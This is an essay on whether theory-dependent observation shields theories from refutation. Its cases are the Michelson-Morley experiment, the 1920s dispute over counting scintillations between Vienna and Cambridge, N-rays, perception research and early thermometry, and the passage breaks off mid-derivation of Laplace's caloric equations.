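# Theory-dependent observation and whether it protects theories from refutation

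## How theory enters observation, and why this seems to protect theories

An observation is theory-dependent, or "theory-laden", when its content, meaning or credibility rests on theoretical assumptions. Most scientific observations are theory-dependent. A nurse who detects a fever with a thermometer relies on some account of how the instrument responds to heat, even if she has never thought about it. Philosophers of science began to debate this dependence in the late 1950s. Some concluded that, because scientists often need a theory to make the observations that test it, the theory may be shielded from refutation, meaning that no result the test could return would count against it even if it were false.

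The worry is easiest to understand from an experiment designed to measure something that exists only if the theory under test is true. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published the most famous example in 1887 as *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*.

### The speed of the Earth through the aether

Physicists of the time took light to be a wave in a medium, the luminiferous aether, that filled all of space. In the French physicist Augustin Fresnel's version, the aether stays at rest (except inside transparent bodies, which carry it along a little) while the Earth moves through it. Michelson and Morley wanted to measure the Earth's speed through the aether. If there is no aether, that speed does not exist, which is different from its being zero.

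Their instrument, an interferometer, splits a beam of light at a glass plate and sends the two halves along arms at right angles. Mirrors return the halves, which interfere where they meet and produce a row of bright and dark bands, or fringes. If one half travels a wavelength farther than before, the row moves by one fringe. The mirrors stood on a stone slab 1.5 metres square, which floated on mercury so that it could turn without distortion. Repeated reflections gave each arm an effective length of about 11 metres. The slab turned once in six minutes while an observer read the position of the fringes at sixteen marks.

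The size of the expected shift follows from a short calculation. Let L be the length of an arm, c the speed of light through the aether and v the speed of the Earth. Along the arm that points in the direction of motion, light gains on the far mirror at c − v and meets the returning plate at c + v, so the round trip takes

L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = 2Lc/(c² − v²).

In that time light covers a distance of very nearly 2L(1 + v²/c²). On the other arm the mirror moves sideways while the light is under way, and the light has to follow two sides of a narrow triangle, a distance of very nearly 2L(1 + v²/2c²). The difference between the two is Lv²/c². A quarter turn of the slab swaps the arms and reverses the difference, so the total change is 2Lv²/c². Dividing by the wavelength λ gives the shift in fringes:

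2Lv²/c²λ.

The Earth's orbital speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. With L = 11 m and λ = 550 nm, the expected shift is 2 × 11 × 10⁻⁸ / (5.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 0.4 of a fringe.

Michelson and Morley found a shift certainly less than a twentieth of the predicted shift and probably less than a fortieth, or under 0.02 and probably under 0.01 of a fringe. Since the shift grows with the square of the speed, the Earth's speed through the aether had to be less than a quarter of its orbital speed, and was probably less than a sixth. They judged this small enough "entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration". Aberration is the yearly change in the stars' apparent positions, which Fresnel had explained well by assuming that the aether is at rest.

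According to the philosopher Ronald Laymon's 1988 analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026), the design of the experiment assumes the theory being tested. The expressions c − v and c + v make sense only if light keeps a fixed speed relative to the aether, and without them the experimenters would have had no reason to float a stone on mercury and turn it.

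Michelson and Morley measured the arms of their interferometer with a light wooden rod and a steel scale, assuming that a body keeps its length whichever way it points. After the null result, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that bodies shrink along the direction of their motion through the aether by exactly the amount that would cancel the expected shift. So the experimenters had apparently assumed the falsehood of the hypothesis that would soon be used to save the aether. Laymon's more surprising point is that this did no harm, because they could have assumed contraction when they determined the length of the arms and the result would have been the same. Contraction shortens an 11-metre arm by 55 nanometres, and putting the shorter length into the formula for the expected shift changes 0.4 only in the ninth decimal place. The same 55 nanometres do matter in the path of the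 light, where they are a tenth of a wavelength. The return trip doubles that and the quarter turn doubles it again, to 0.4, the full expected shift. When Morley and Dayton Miller later set out to test contraction itself, they too ignored it when they measured their arms.

More ordinary assumptions caused as much trouble. These were auxiliary assumptions, which are any assumptions besides the theory under test that one needs to derive a prediction or interpret a result. In *Experimental expectations versus realities*, a review of a book by Laymon and the physicist Allan Franklin, Maudlin (2020) mentions that a temperature difference of 1/500 of a degree between the arms of the interferometer might have misled the experimenters, but anything that shielded the arms from such differences might also have blocked the aether wind. Michelson and Morley had put a wooden cover over the optics. In a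 supplement to their paper, they suggested another trial on a mountain top, with a glass cover or none.

### Seeing, meaning and assuming

Theory can affect what people see, what their words mean, and the assumptions behind a measurement. The three authors who made the subject famous did not all have the same one of these effects in mind.

Norwood Russell Hanson coined the phrase "theory-laden" in a discussion of seeing in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Johannes Kepler, who thought that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Tycho Brahe, who thought that the Sun goes round the Earth, watching the dawn together, and argued that in one sense they do not see the same thing. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson conflates two senses of "see". The same light reaches both men's eyes, but they interpret it differently, much as two people can look at a house and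 only one recognises his childhood home. This seems right, but it leaves open how far expectation can alter what an observer honestly reports, which experiments would have to settle. According to the editor of Hanson's papers, whom Norton quotes, Hanson did not mean to attack the objectivity of science.

Thomas Kuhn worried about objectivity. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described scientists as working within paradigms, frameworks of shared theory, method and model problems that direct their attention. Kuhn supposed that a follower of Aristotle watching a swinging stone would have measured its weight, the height to which it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest, whereas Galileo attended to the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Kuhn also argued that scientists in rival paradigms have no neutral language for stating the consequences of both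 theories, so neither side can prove in debate that its theory is better. He cannot have meant that scientists always get the results their paradigm leads them to expect, though people often read him that way. *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (Franklin 2015) points out that, in Kuhn's own account, revolutions are driven by anomalies, which are results that disagree with the paradigm.

Paul Feyerabend took this idea furthest, arguing in "Problems of Empiricism" (1965) that observation sentences get their meaning from the theories they belong to. On his view, when a theory changes, so do those meanings, and two sufficiently different theories share no observation statements. A crucial experiment between them is then impossible, because nobody can state its outcome in terms that both sides accept.

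Norton considers Feyerabend's case the most rigorous of the three but still rejects it. His remedy, which he calls winding back, is to start from the published result and trace the chain back towards the object, to a stage that people can describe without any term from the theories in dispute. This is easy for Michelson and Morley, because a believer in the aether and a follower of Einstein can both say that the fringes hardly moved as the stone turned. In 1926 Miller repeated the experiment and reported that the fringes did shift, in step with the time of day. He described this as an aether wind, but both camps agreed that his result, if correct, favoured the aether over special relativity. Einstein understood the claim but suspected uneven temperatures in the apparatus.

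The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an older example from chemistry. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by adding "nitrous air" to it over water and noting the change in water level. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies were supposed to give off. Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen, but he went on reporting the same levels as Priestley.

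Assumptions in a measurement are harder to deal with. A second observer or a camera can reveal a visual mistake, and winding back settles many disputes about words. But an assumption used in the calculation affects the result, and looking more carefully at the fringes will not expose it. If theories are protected from their own evidence, the protection most likely comes from such assumptions.

### The argument for shielding

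Peter Kosso's entry *Observation* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the fear that theory-laden observation "would guarantee success".

1. To test a theory, scientists must make observations that bear on it.
2. They cannot plan, describe or interpret those observations without assumptions, and some of the assumptions come from the theory itself.
3. So they use the theory in producing the evidence.
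4. If they use the theory in producing the evidence, the evidence could not have gone against the theory.
5. So no observation can count against the theory.

Kosso suggests questioning premise 2. All observation may depend on some theory, but often it is a different theory from the one under test. An astronomer relies on optics when she uses a telescope to test a claim about planets. When the two theories differ in this way, the test is not circular. This does not apply to Michelson and Morley, because the shift they expected came directly from the aether theory they were testing.

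Premise 4 is doubtful because it infers that a theory could not have failed from the fact that the experimenters used it. The 1887 experiment is a counterexample. Michelson and Morley used the aether theory to choose the apparatus, predict the result and translate the fringes into a speed, and the theory still failed. Mathematicians often disprove a statement in a similar way, by assuming it and deriving a contradiction. Michelson and Morley assumed a resting aether, derived a fringe shift of 0.4 and found less than 0.02. The theory determined what they should expect, but it had no influence on where the fringes appeared. Franklin gives another case from the end of the same century. Physicists measured the radiation from hot bodies and described their results entirely in the language of classical physics, but the results disagreed with its predictions so badly that Max Planck introduced the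 quantum.

Yet premise 4 is sometimes true. Suppose that Michelson and Morley had lost their wooden rod and had calculated the length of the arms, L, from the fringes, using the same formula. A shift of 0.4 would have given them 11 metres. A shift of 0.1 would have given them 2.75 metres, which they would have recorded as the arm's length, and they would have seen no conflict with the aether theory. Philosophers call it inferential circularity to use a measurement as evidence for an assumption on which that measurement depends. The real experiment used the same theory and formula, but Michelson and Morley had measured L in another way. Whether a test is sound or empty therefore depends on which quantities the theory supplied, not on whether the theory was used at all.

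Philosophers today mostly take this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have largely given up hope of a purely observational basis for science. Many ask why anyone should have wanted one, since a number in a laboratory notebook is useless to someone who lacks the background assumptions to recognise it as a temperature. According to the same entry, assuming the theory under test is often benign and even necessary. The serious trouble comes when the theory's role guarantees a favourable result, and whether it does has to be established case by case. Franklin declares the philosophical problems of theory-dependence solved and only the practical ones still open. That is a fair verdict on the general argument, but it should give little reassurance about a particular experiment, because the practical problems include the design of the apparatus, the choice of data and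 the experimenter's wishes.

### How much an agreeing result is worth

Tests range by degrees from sound to empty, and the likelihood ratio helps to compare them. It is the probability of a result if the theory is true, divided by the probability of that result if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Multiplying the odds one gave the theory before the test by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterward.

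If a true theory passes a test 95 times in 100 and a false one only 5 times in 100, passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Someone who began with even odds should then give the theory a probability of 95 per cent. If the test is instead arranged so that a false theory passes 90 times in 100, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the same person should move from 50 per cent to only 51. It would take about 55 independent passes of the second test to provide as much evidence as one pass of the first.

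A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, in the sound test and 0.05/0.10, or 1 to 2, in the nearly shielded one. A failure in the nearly shielded test still counts against the theory, but it is rare, since even a false theory produces one only once in ten tries. A long record of agreement from such a test may look impressive but give the theory almost no support.

We can't tell from either probability whether anyone used the theory. Using it weakens the test if doing so makes agreement more likely when the theory is false. Otherwise, the test stays as strong as it was.

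The likelihood ratio also explains why the 1887 experiment took place. Franklin (2004) observes in *Doing Much About Nothing* that any null result raises the question of whether the effect is absent or the apparatus could not have detected it. Michelson had found no shift with a smaller instrument in 1881, but he had overlooked the effect of the Earth's motion on the crosswise beam. Alfred Potier noticed the mistake, Lorentz analysed it, and the correction halved the expected shift to 0.04 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley conceded that experimental error might have hidden a shift that small. A null result was therefore fairly probable whether Fresnel was right or wrong, and the likelihood ratio was not far from 1. To fix this, they made the arm ten times as long. Potier and Lorentz were both working within the aether theory when they showed that the evidence against it was weak, and their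 criticism prompted a much riskier test for the theory.

Michelson and Morley acknowledged one remaining loophole. The whole solar system also moves, in a way that nobody then knew well, and its motion might have happened to cancel the Earth's orbital motion that July. They thought this unlikely and planned to repeat the observations every three months. If the two motions had cancelled in July, they would have added together half a year later, and the shift, which is proportional to the square of the speed, would have been 1.6 fringes.

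Exact figures are rarely available outside examples like these. "The theory is false" covers every rival, including those nobody has thought of, and for a broad theory no one can say how probable a result would be across all of them. The ratio is easier to estimate against a specific alternative, and even a rough estimate is usually enough to distinguish a ratio of 19 from one of 1.06.

### Four ways to protect a theory

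If the mere use of a theory does not shield it, something else must. There are four possibilities.

1. The procedure can return only agreement.
2. Contrary data never enter the record.
3. Whenever a contrary result appears, the theory's defenders blame an auxiliary assumption.
4. The theory is too vague for any result to contradict it.

The interferometer without a wooden rod belongs under the first heading. So does a more realistic case from social science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Researchers convinced that divorce harms families may ask divorced people only about harm. The answers can then describe harm or its absence, but not a benefit. Anderson says such research "is rigged in advance".

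The same entry illustrates the second with an example from Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology. A researcher studying orgasm in female stumptail macaques had set his equipment to start recording when the male's heart rate went up. Lloyd pointed out to him that the great majority of these orgasms occur during sex among females. He replied that he knew that, but was interested only in the important ones. The animals regularly behaved in ways that contradicted the assumption that female sexuality matters only for reproduction, but his equipment was not set to record that behavior.

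It is always logically possible to move the blame to another assumption, as Pierre Duhem had argued long before Hanson wrote. The blog post *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) lists this among six claims that the philosopher Harold Brown found under the name of theory-dependence, and remarks that a truly perverse scientist could keep any favourite hypothesis by giving up the whole of physics. The proposal that moving bodies contract was a respectable move of this kind, since it kept the aether and gave up the assumption that the arms of the apparatus hold their length. Whether it was more than an excuse depends on whether anyone could test it separately. Adolf Grünbaum thought that a later experiment by Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike, which used arms of unequal length, was such a test. Laymon (1980), in *Independent Testability*, disagreed. He argued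 that, given the real difficulties, the experiment could not test the aether theory without contraction, and that if one ignored the difficulties it became another version of Michelson and Morley's. But one rescue does not protect a theory from later tests, because its defenders have to find another each time, and further experiments left the aether's defenders fewer and fewer ways to do so. Roberts reports in a survey that the Michelson-Morley and Kennedy-Thorndike experiments, together with a third by Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell, are enough to derive the basic equations of special relativity to within about 0.1 per cent.

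Vagueness can protect a theory even before any result comes in. Fresnel's aether theory could be refuted because it predicted a shift of a definite size. Michelson and Morley also discussed a rival account by George Stokes, in which the aether at the Earth's surface moves with the Earth, so no shift should appear. Lorentz had shown that Stokes's conditions contradict one another. A physicist who believed only that there is an aether, without choosing between Fresnel and Stokes, could have accepted either a shift of 0.4 or no shift. Karl Popper made much the same complaint about the psychologies of Freud and Adler.

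## Flashes on a screen: when expectation changes what people see

In the 1920s, physicists in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about how many flashes of light had appeared on a small screen. In *The Radioactivists*, Hughes (1993) reconstructs the dispute from the physicists' letters and notebooks.

### Counting particles in the dark

Ernest Rutherford, who took over the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge in 1919, studied the atomic nucleus by bombarding light elements with alpha particles, the fast helium nuclei that some radioactive sources emit. Occasionally an alpha particle knocked a hydrogen nucleus, or proton, out of an atom in the target. Rutherford detected the protons with a zinc sulphide screen, which gives a faint flash, or scintillation, where a particle strikes it. Observers let their eyes adapt to a dark room, then counted flashes through a microscope for less than a minute at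 a time. Protons travel farther through matter than alpha particles do, so an absorber of the right thickness in front of the screen stopped the alpha particles and let the protons through. Flashes behind the absorber were the evidence that nuclei in the target had broken up.

Rutherford and his colleague James Chadwick at first found protons from only six elements. Rutherford suggested that these nuclei had a special structure, with protons circling a core like satellites, so that an alpha particle could knock one off. In September 1923 Hans Pettersson, a Swedish oceanographer working at Stefan Meyer's Radium Institute in Vienna, and his collaborator Gerhard Kirsch reported protons from beryllium, lithium, magnesium and silicon, none of which had broken up in Cambridge. The next year they added carbon and oxygen. Pettersson thought instead that the impact made the whole nucleus unstable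 and it then exploded, which could happen in any element.

Each laboratory's counts therefore suited its own theory, as the argument for shielding implies, though not perfectly. When Rutherford and Chadwick moved their detector to a right angle with the beam in 1924, they found protons from seven more elements, including magnesium and silicon, as Vienna had reported. They also had to give up a particle of mass 3 that Rutherford had built into his models of the nucleus in 1920. The laboratories disagreed most clearly about carbon, from which Vienna counted many protons and Cambridge practically none. As late as April 1927, Kirsch and Pettersson (1927), in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln*, described the contradictions between the two laboratories as considerable.

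The two sides also disagreed about what a good observer could do. Pettersson and Kirsch believed that the eye could tell an alpha particle's flash from a proton's, because the first was about six times as bright. Rutherford privately called this "terribly dangerous". Chadwick checked his own observers with a method that Hans Geiger and a colleague had devised, in which two people watch the same screen through separate microscopes and press a key at each flash. Let N be the true number of flashes, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the fractions that the two observers catch. The first records N₁ = λ₁N and the second N₂ = λ₂N. If they miss flashes independently, the number that both record is C = λ₁λ₂N. It follows that

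λ₁ = C/N₂, λ₂ = C/N₁ and N = N₁N₂/C.

If two observers record 90 and 80 flashes, 72 of them in common, there were 100 flashes, and the observers caught 90 and 80 per cent of them. Chadwick found his observers trustworthy by this measure. But the method could only estimate how many flashes people missed, not how many they imagined, because it assumes that nobody presses the key without a flash. If the first observer adds 20 imaginary flashes to her 90, the formula gives a total of 122 flashes and lowers the *second* observer's efficiency from 80 to 65 per cent.

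### Chadwick's test

Pettersson visited Cambridge in the spring of 1927, which settled nothing, and Chadwick went to Vienna that December. On a Saturday evening he watched a short run on carbon. He saw no protons himself, while the two women who were counting found a few. On Monday 12 December, with Pettersson away, he took over the experiment. He left the apparatus alone and kept the Vienna counters at the microscope, but he now chose the order of the counts and kept it to himself. Some counts were ordinary ones, behind absorbers of various thicknesses. In others he cut off the alpha particles, so that nothing could break up the carbon. He wrote to Rutherford that he had run the counters up and down the scale "like a cat on a piano". These are the numbers he sent, as Hughes gives them:

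| Arrangement | Flashes in each 20-second count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Thin absorber, alpha particles and protons can pass | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| Thicker absorber, protons only | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Thicker still | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Thicker still | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Thickest | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

The three middle absorbers, where any protons from carbon should have appeared, gave 25 flashes in 15 counts, an average of 1.7. The blank runs gave 18 flashes in 8 counts, a slightly higher average of about 2.3. The numbers are too small for the difference to mean anything, and carbon might still have contributed about half a flash per count without anyone noticing. Chadwick cautiously told Rutherford that the results did not prove there was nothing from carbon but made it "doubtful that there is much". Present-day atomic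 masses support his doubt. They imply that an alpha particle needs about 6.6 million electronvolts to knock a proton out of a carbon nucleus, and alpha particles from polonium, the source in this experiment, have only 5.3 million.

A count of about two flashes was thus roughly as probable without disintegration as with it, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1, most likely because the counters normally knew when to expect protons. At a conference in Cambridge the following summer, one physicist suggested another explanation, that the Vienna observers had been counting beta particles, or fast electrons. Stray particles could account for flashes in the blank runs, but they would not easily explain why Vienna found an excess from carbon for years and then lost it when the counters no longer knew the order. Counters who imagined flashes at a steady rate would also rarely have reported none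 three times in a row, as happened behind the thickest absorber, so perhaps they had some clue to its thickness.

Blaming untrained helpers would be a mistake. Chadwick reported that three young women did all the counting because Pettersson thought men got bored with it. But women made up a third of the institute's researchers and published about as often as the men, according to Rentetzi's *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938* (2003).

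Pettersson was furious. Meyer was angry too, but he accepted the result and offered to retract the Vienna work publicly. Chadwick declined, and the two sides agreed to drop the matter quietly, so physicists elsewhere went on treating the question as open. Hughes thinks Meyer gave way partly because he knew what people can be made to see in the dark. In 1924 Meyer and a colleague had exposed a famous medium by reproducing his whole séance and then repeating the tricks with the lights on. Hughes also stresses how unequal the visits were. Pettersson had only been shown round Cambridge, whereas Chadwick took control in Vienna and imposed his own laboratory's rules. The complaint is fair, since nobody from Vienna ever ran blank counts on Rutherford's observers.

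Physicists soon replaced the eye with electrical counters, but this did not immediately produce agreement. The early counters were unreliable. Patrick Blackett, who worked at the Cavendish, joked that to get one going "you had to spit on the wire on some Friday evening in Lent". Walther Bothe and H. Fränz in Berlin used a counter in 1927 and found no protons from carbon. But they also found none from silicon, sodium or fluorine, from which both Cambridge and Vienna had reported protons, so Pettersson could blame the instrument.

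### N-rays

A similar test had discredited a reported discovery in French physics two decades earlier. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new radiation that he called N-rays. It was supposed to brighten a small spark or a faintly glowing surface, and observers judged the change by eye. According to Brewer and Lambert's *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, about a hundred scientists published some 300 papers on N-rays. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904. Blondlot showed him how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and located its bright points by moving a thin glowing line through the beam. Wood could see no change in brightness. When he removed the prism in the dark, the readings continued as before.

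If N-rays had been real, removing the prism should have destroyed the spectrum. Blondlot's own account implied this, so Wood did not need a rival theory of radiation to know it.

### How far belief reaches into perception

The Vienna and Nancy cases show that sincere people can report things that did not happen, but they do not show how. The counters may really have seen flashes, or they may have been unsure and decided in favour of what they expected. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about these two possibilities since the 1940s.

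In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman (1949) showed 28 students playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for a hundredth of a second at first and then for longer, up to a full second, until the student named it correctly. Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise wrong-coloured ones. At short exposures, they often confidently called a black four of hearts an ordinary four of hearts or an ordinary four of spades. Some compromised and saw a red six of spades as purple. Even at a full second, students failed to recognise about a tenth of the wrong-coloured cards.

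Kuhn made this experiment famous. He took it as a model, or at least a metaphor, of scientific discovery, in which people first fit an anomaly into what they already know, then grow uneasy, and finally change their categories. He suspected that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself". But the experiment gives little support to the idea that expectation stops people from seeing contrary evidence. Students' expectations delayed their recognition of the trick cards, but with a longer look they identified nine in ten, and after spotting one or two they recognised the next much faster.

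The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), agrees with the psychologists that perception involves inference, since the light reaching the eye fits many possible scenes and the visual system has to settle on one. But he denies that this inference can draw on everything a person believes. His main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line ending in fins that open outward looks longer than an equal line ending in arrowheads. The finned line still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. If beliefs could freely influence perception, that knowledge should make the lines look equal.

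Fodor concludes that perceptual systems are modules, which make inferences only from the stimulus and a small fixed stock of assumptions. Physicists with opposite theories can therefore see the same thing, including a failed prediction of the theory they prefer. Fodor concedes that training may change what a module contains, within limits. He also concedes that only appearances are isolated from theory, because a person deciding what to *believe* about the lines uses everything she knows. This second concession matters a great deal for Vienna, where the notebooks recorded what people had decided they saw.

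Paul Churchland replied in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) that people can learn to switch an ambiguous drawing from a duck to a rabbit at will, and that people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt to them within weeks. He also argued that a fixed stock of built-in assumptions would not make observation neutral, because everyone would then share a theory that might be false. Fodor answered that neither example involves a belief changing what someone sees. People adapt to the lenses by moving about for weeks, not by being told that the world is the right way up. This answer seems right, but it does not refute Churchland's point about shared assumptions.

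Recent work has strengthened Fodor's example but undermined his explanation of it. He repeated the textbook story that people acquire the illusion by living among walls and corners, which they learn to read as near or far. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, collect evidence against this. Some fish are susceptible to the illusion, and so were children born blind when surgeons first gave them sight, though neither had spent years looking at corners.

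Meanwhile psychologists had reported many effects of belief and desire on vision, for instance that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper. Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016), in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, argued that none of these studies had established such an effect. In some, the researchers had mistaken participants' judgments for what they saw. In others, the participants had guessed what the experimenter wanted. When Frank Durgin and colleagues told people that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, the hill no longer seemed steeper to them.

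The most ingenious of their checks is named after El Greco. According to an old story, he painted elongated figures because a defect in his eyes stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, cancelling the distortion. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people who hold a long rod see a doorway-like gap as narrower. The original participants had matched the gap against a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl had people match it against a second gap of the same kind. If the rod made gaps look narrower, both would have looked narrower and the effect would have disappeared. It remained, so it could not have been an effect on how gaps look. Chadwick's blank runs also checked for an effect where it should have vanished.

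Critics replied that Firestone and Scholl had defined perception too narrowly. Gary Lupyan objected that they treated attention as a mere change of input, like turning one's head. Attending to a colour or a kind of object can alter how the brain processes the whole scene, and what people attend to depends on what they know. In 2013, he and Emily Ward had shown people pictures in one eye while flashing patterns into the other, which almost hid the pictures. Hearing a word such as "pumpkin" helped people detect a pumpkin that was really there, so knowledge improved their detection.

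*A Neural Basis for Distinguishing Imagination from Reality* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Vienna's dark room. Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues asked 26 people to look for a faint pattern in visual noise while imagining either that pattern or a different one. The pattern was present in half of the trials. When people vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they more often reported that it was there, even when the screen showed only noise. Brain scans linked these reports to stronger activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, and to regions involved in decisions. Imagining something on instruction is different from believing a theory, but the result makes it plausible that someone waiting in the dark for a faint flash sometimes mistakes an imagined flash for a real one.

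Brewer and Lambert had proposed a compromise well before most of this work. They think Fodor is right about the illusion but wrong that theory never affects perception. In their view, theory has a strong effect only when the stimulus is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge. They cite a study by Richard Gunstone and Richard White in which students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall. Students who expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had. Astronomers with early telescopes drew Saturn with moons or handles for 50 years before anyone drew a ring. By contrast, Tycho Brahe saw a new star in 1572 although he had every reason to think no new star could appear, and a physicist's theory is unlikely to make a needle pointing to 10 look as if it points to 5.

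This fits the cases well, with two qualifications. First, the falling-ball study recorded what students wrote down, so it cannot separate seeing from judging, and Firestone and Scholl would not count it as evidence about perception. This hardly matters for testing theories, because a false record is just as misleading whether the observer misperceived or misjudged. Second, and more seriously, scientists often work at the limit of what their instruments can detect, so hard-to-see stimuli are common exactly where theories are in dispute. Clear instruments protect against the influence of expectation, but scientists may have to establish a new effect before anyone can build an instrument that shows it clearly.

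### Testing for neutral observation

In 2015, Gerhard Schurz proposed a way to test by experiment whether people with different theories can report the same thing. The test uses what he calls ostensive learnability. A teacher shows people examples and counterexamples of a concept and says only which is which. If people from any background learn to sort new cases in the same way, the concept is a good candidate for a theory-neutral one. "Red" should pass this test, but "X-ray tube" should not.

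Ioannis Votsis compares this with his own proposal in *Theory-ladenness* (2018). Both aim to put people with different theoretical commitments in conditions where they must rely on bare observation, or something as close as possible. If their judgments then converge, theory-neutral observation becomes more credible. Votsis adds that the best explanation of such convergence is that the judgments are true.

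The last step is doubtful. Nearly everyone agrees that the finned line looks longer, and if they judged by looks alone they would all reach the same false conclusion. This is Churchland's point about shared assumptions again. Convergence shows that an observation does not depend on the theories the observers disagree about. This independence is a weaker property than truth, but it is often enough to decide between two theories.

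Rutherford and Pettersson disagreed about what an alpha particle does to a carbon nucleus, but on both their theories carbon gives off no protons if no alpha particle hits it. When the Vienna counters kept reporting flashes without alpha particles, Meyer could see what was wrong without believing in satellites or trusting Cambridge's counters over his own. The Vienna counters had probably been recording false counts for years because of what they expected to see. Chadwick exposed the false counts by using a condition for which both theories made the same prediction, and by not telling the counters when it applied.

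## Thermometers: measuring a quantity with the law that needs testing

Two people who read a mercury thermometer in good light will agree on the height of the mercury, whatever they believe about heat. They need theory only to convert that height into a temperature. For that they must know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, and finding that out by experiment would require measuring the mercury's temperature, which takes a thermometer.

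The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with a law) in his history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, describe its general form. Scientists want to know a quantity X that they cannot observe, so they infer it from a quantity Y that they can, using a law X = f(Y). But to discover or test f, they would need values of X as well as Y, and they cannot get values of X without f.

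Instrument makers got round the difficulty by marking the height of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then dividing the space between into equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. It cannot be true of every liquid, because thermometers made in this way disagree between the two marks:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
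| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who trusts mercury will conclude that alcohol expands slowly at first and faster later, while someone who trusts alcohol will conclude that mercury does half its expanding in the first 44 degrees and the rest in the remaining 56. Both descriptions fit every reading in the table. Water is easier to dismiss, because it shrinks a little as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees. A water thermometer can therefore stand at the same height at two different temperatures, so it can't be used even to tell which of two cold days was colder.

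The marks at 0 and 100 caused trouble too. Granados Mateo (2026) recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the best thermometers of the 1770s disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out of it. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Steam at standard pressure proved a steadier mark than the water. But experimenters could find this out without a law of expansion, since they only had to check whether the liquid in a thermometer returned to the same height each time.

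### Mixtures and caloric

De Luc also tried to find out which liquid expands most evenly. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, mixed in an insulated vessel, should settle at 50, and one can calculate the temperature of any other mixture in the same way. De Luc compared thermometer readings in such mixtures with the calculated values. His scale had 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, and in a mixture that should have been at 40, mercury stood at 38.6, olive oil at 37.8, alcohol at 33.7 and water at 19.2. Mercury was never off by more than 1.4 degrees, and De Luc concluded in 1772 that "nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers".

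De Luc's calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. If it took a tenth more heat per degree above 50°C than below, equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C would settle at about 52.3°C when mixed. Later measurements put the real variation at around 1 per cent, so his assumption was a good one, but nobody in 1772 could have checked it without a thermometer they already trusted.

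Theories of heat did not help, because the many physicists who thought of heat as a substance, caloric, disagreed about how it behaves. William Irvine's followers compared a body's temperature to the level of water in a bucket, since it depends on how much caloric the body holds and on its capacity for caloric. John Dalton, who took this view, pointed out in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix. He inferred that their capacity falls and their temperature rises, so De Luc's mixtures had been hotter than De Luc calculated. René-Just Haüy, who followed Lavoisier, had argued in 1803 that some caloric expands a body without warming it, and that cold bodies take up more of this hidden caloric. On his account, De Luc's mixtures had been colder than calculated. Mercury's reading of 38.6 might therefore have been exactly correct if Haüy was right, but it was further off than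 De Luc thought if Dalton was.

Caloric theorists did tend to agree that gases make the best thermometers, because the attraction between molecules is so weak in a gas that little can interfere with the effect of heat. This does not prove that a gas expands evenly. Its volume could depend on temperature alone and still grow faster at some temperatures than at others. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to close the gap with a derivation. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the amount of free caloric in each of its molecules. Laplace assumed that the caloric in two molecules makes them repel each other with a force proportional to c², and that the pressure of one layer of gas on another also grows with ρ²:

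P = K₁ρ²c².

He took temperature to be the density of the caloric that molecules send out into the space around them, which gave

T = K₂ρc².

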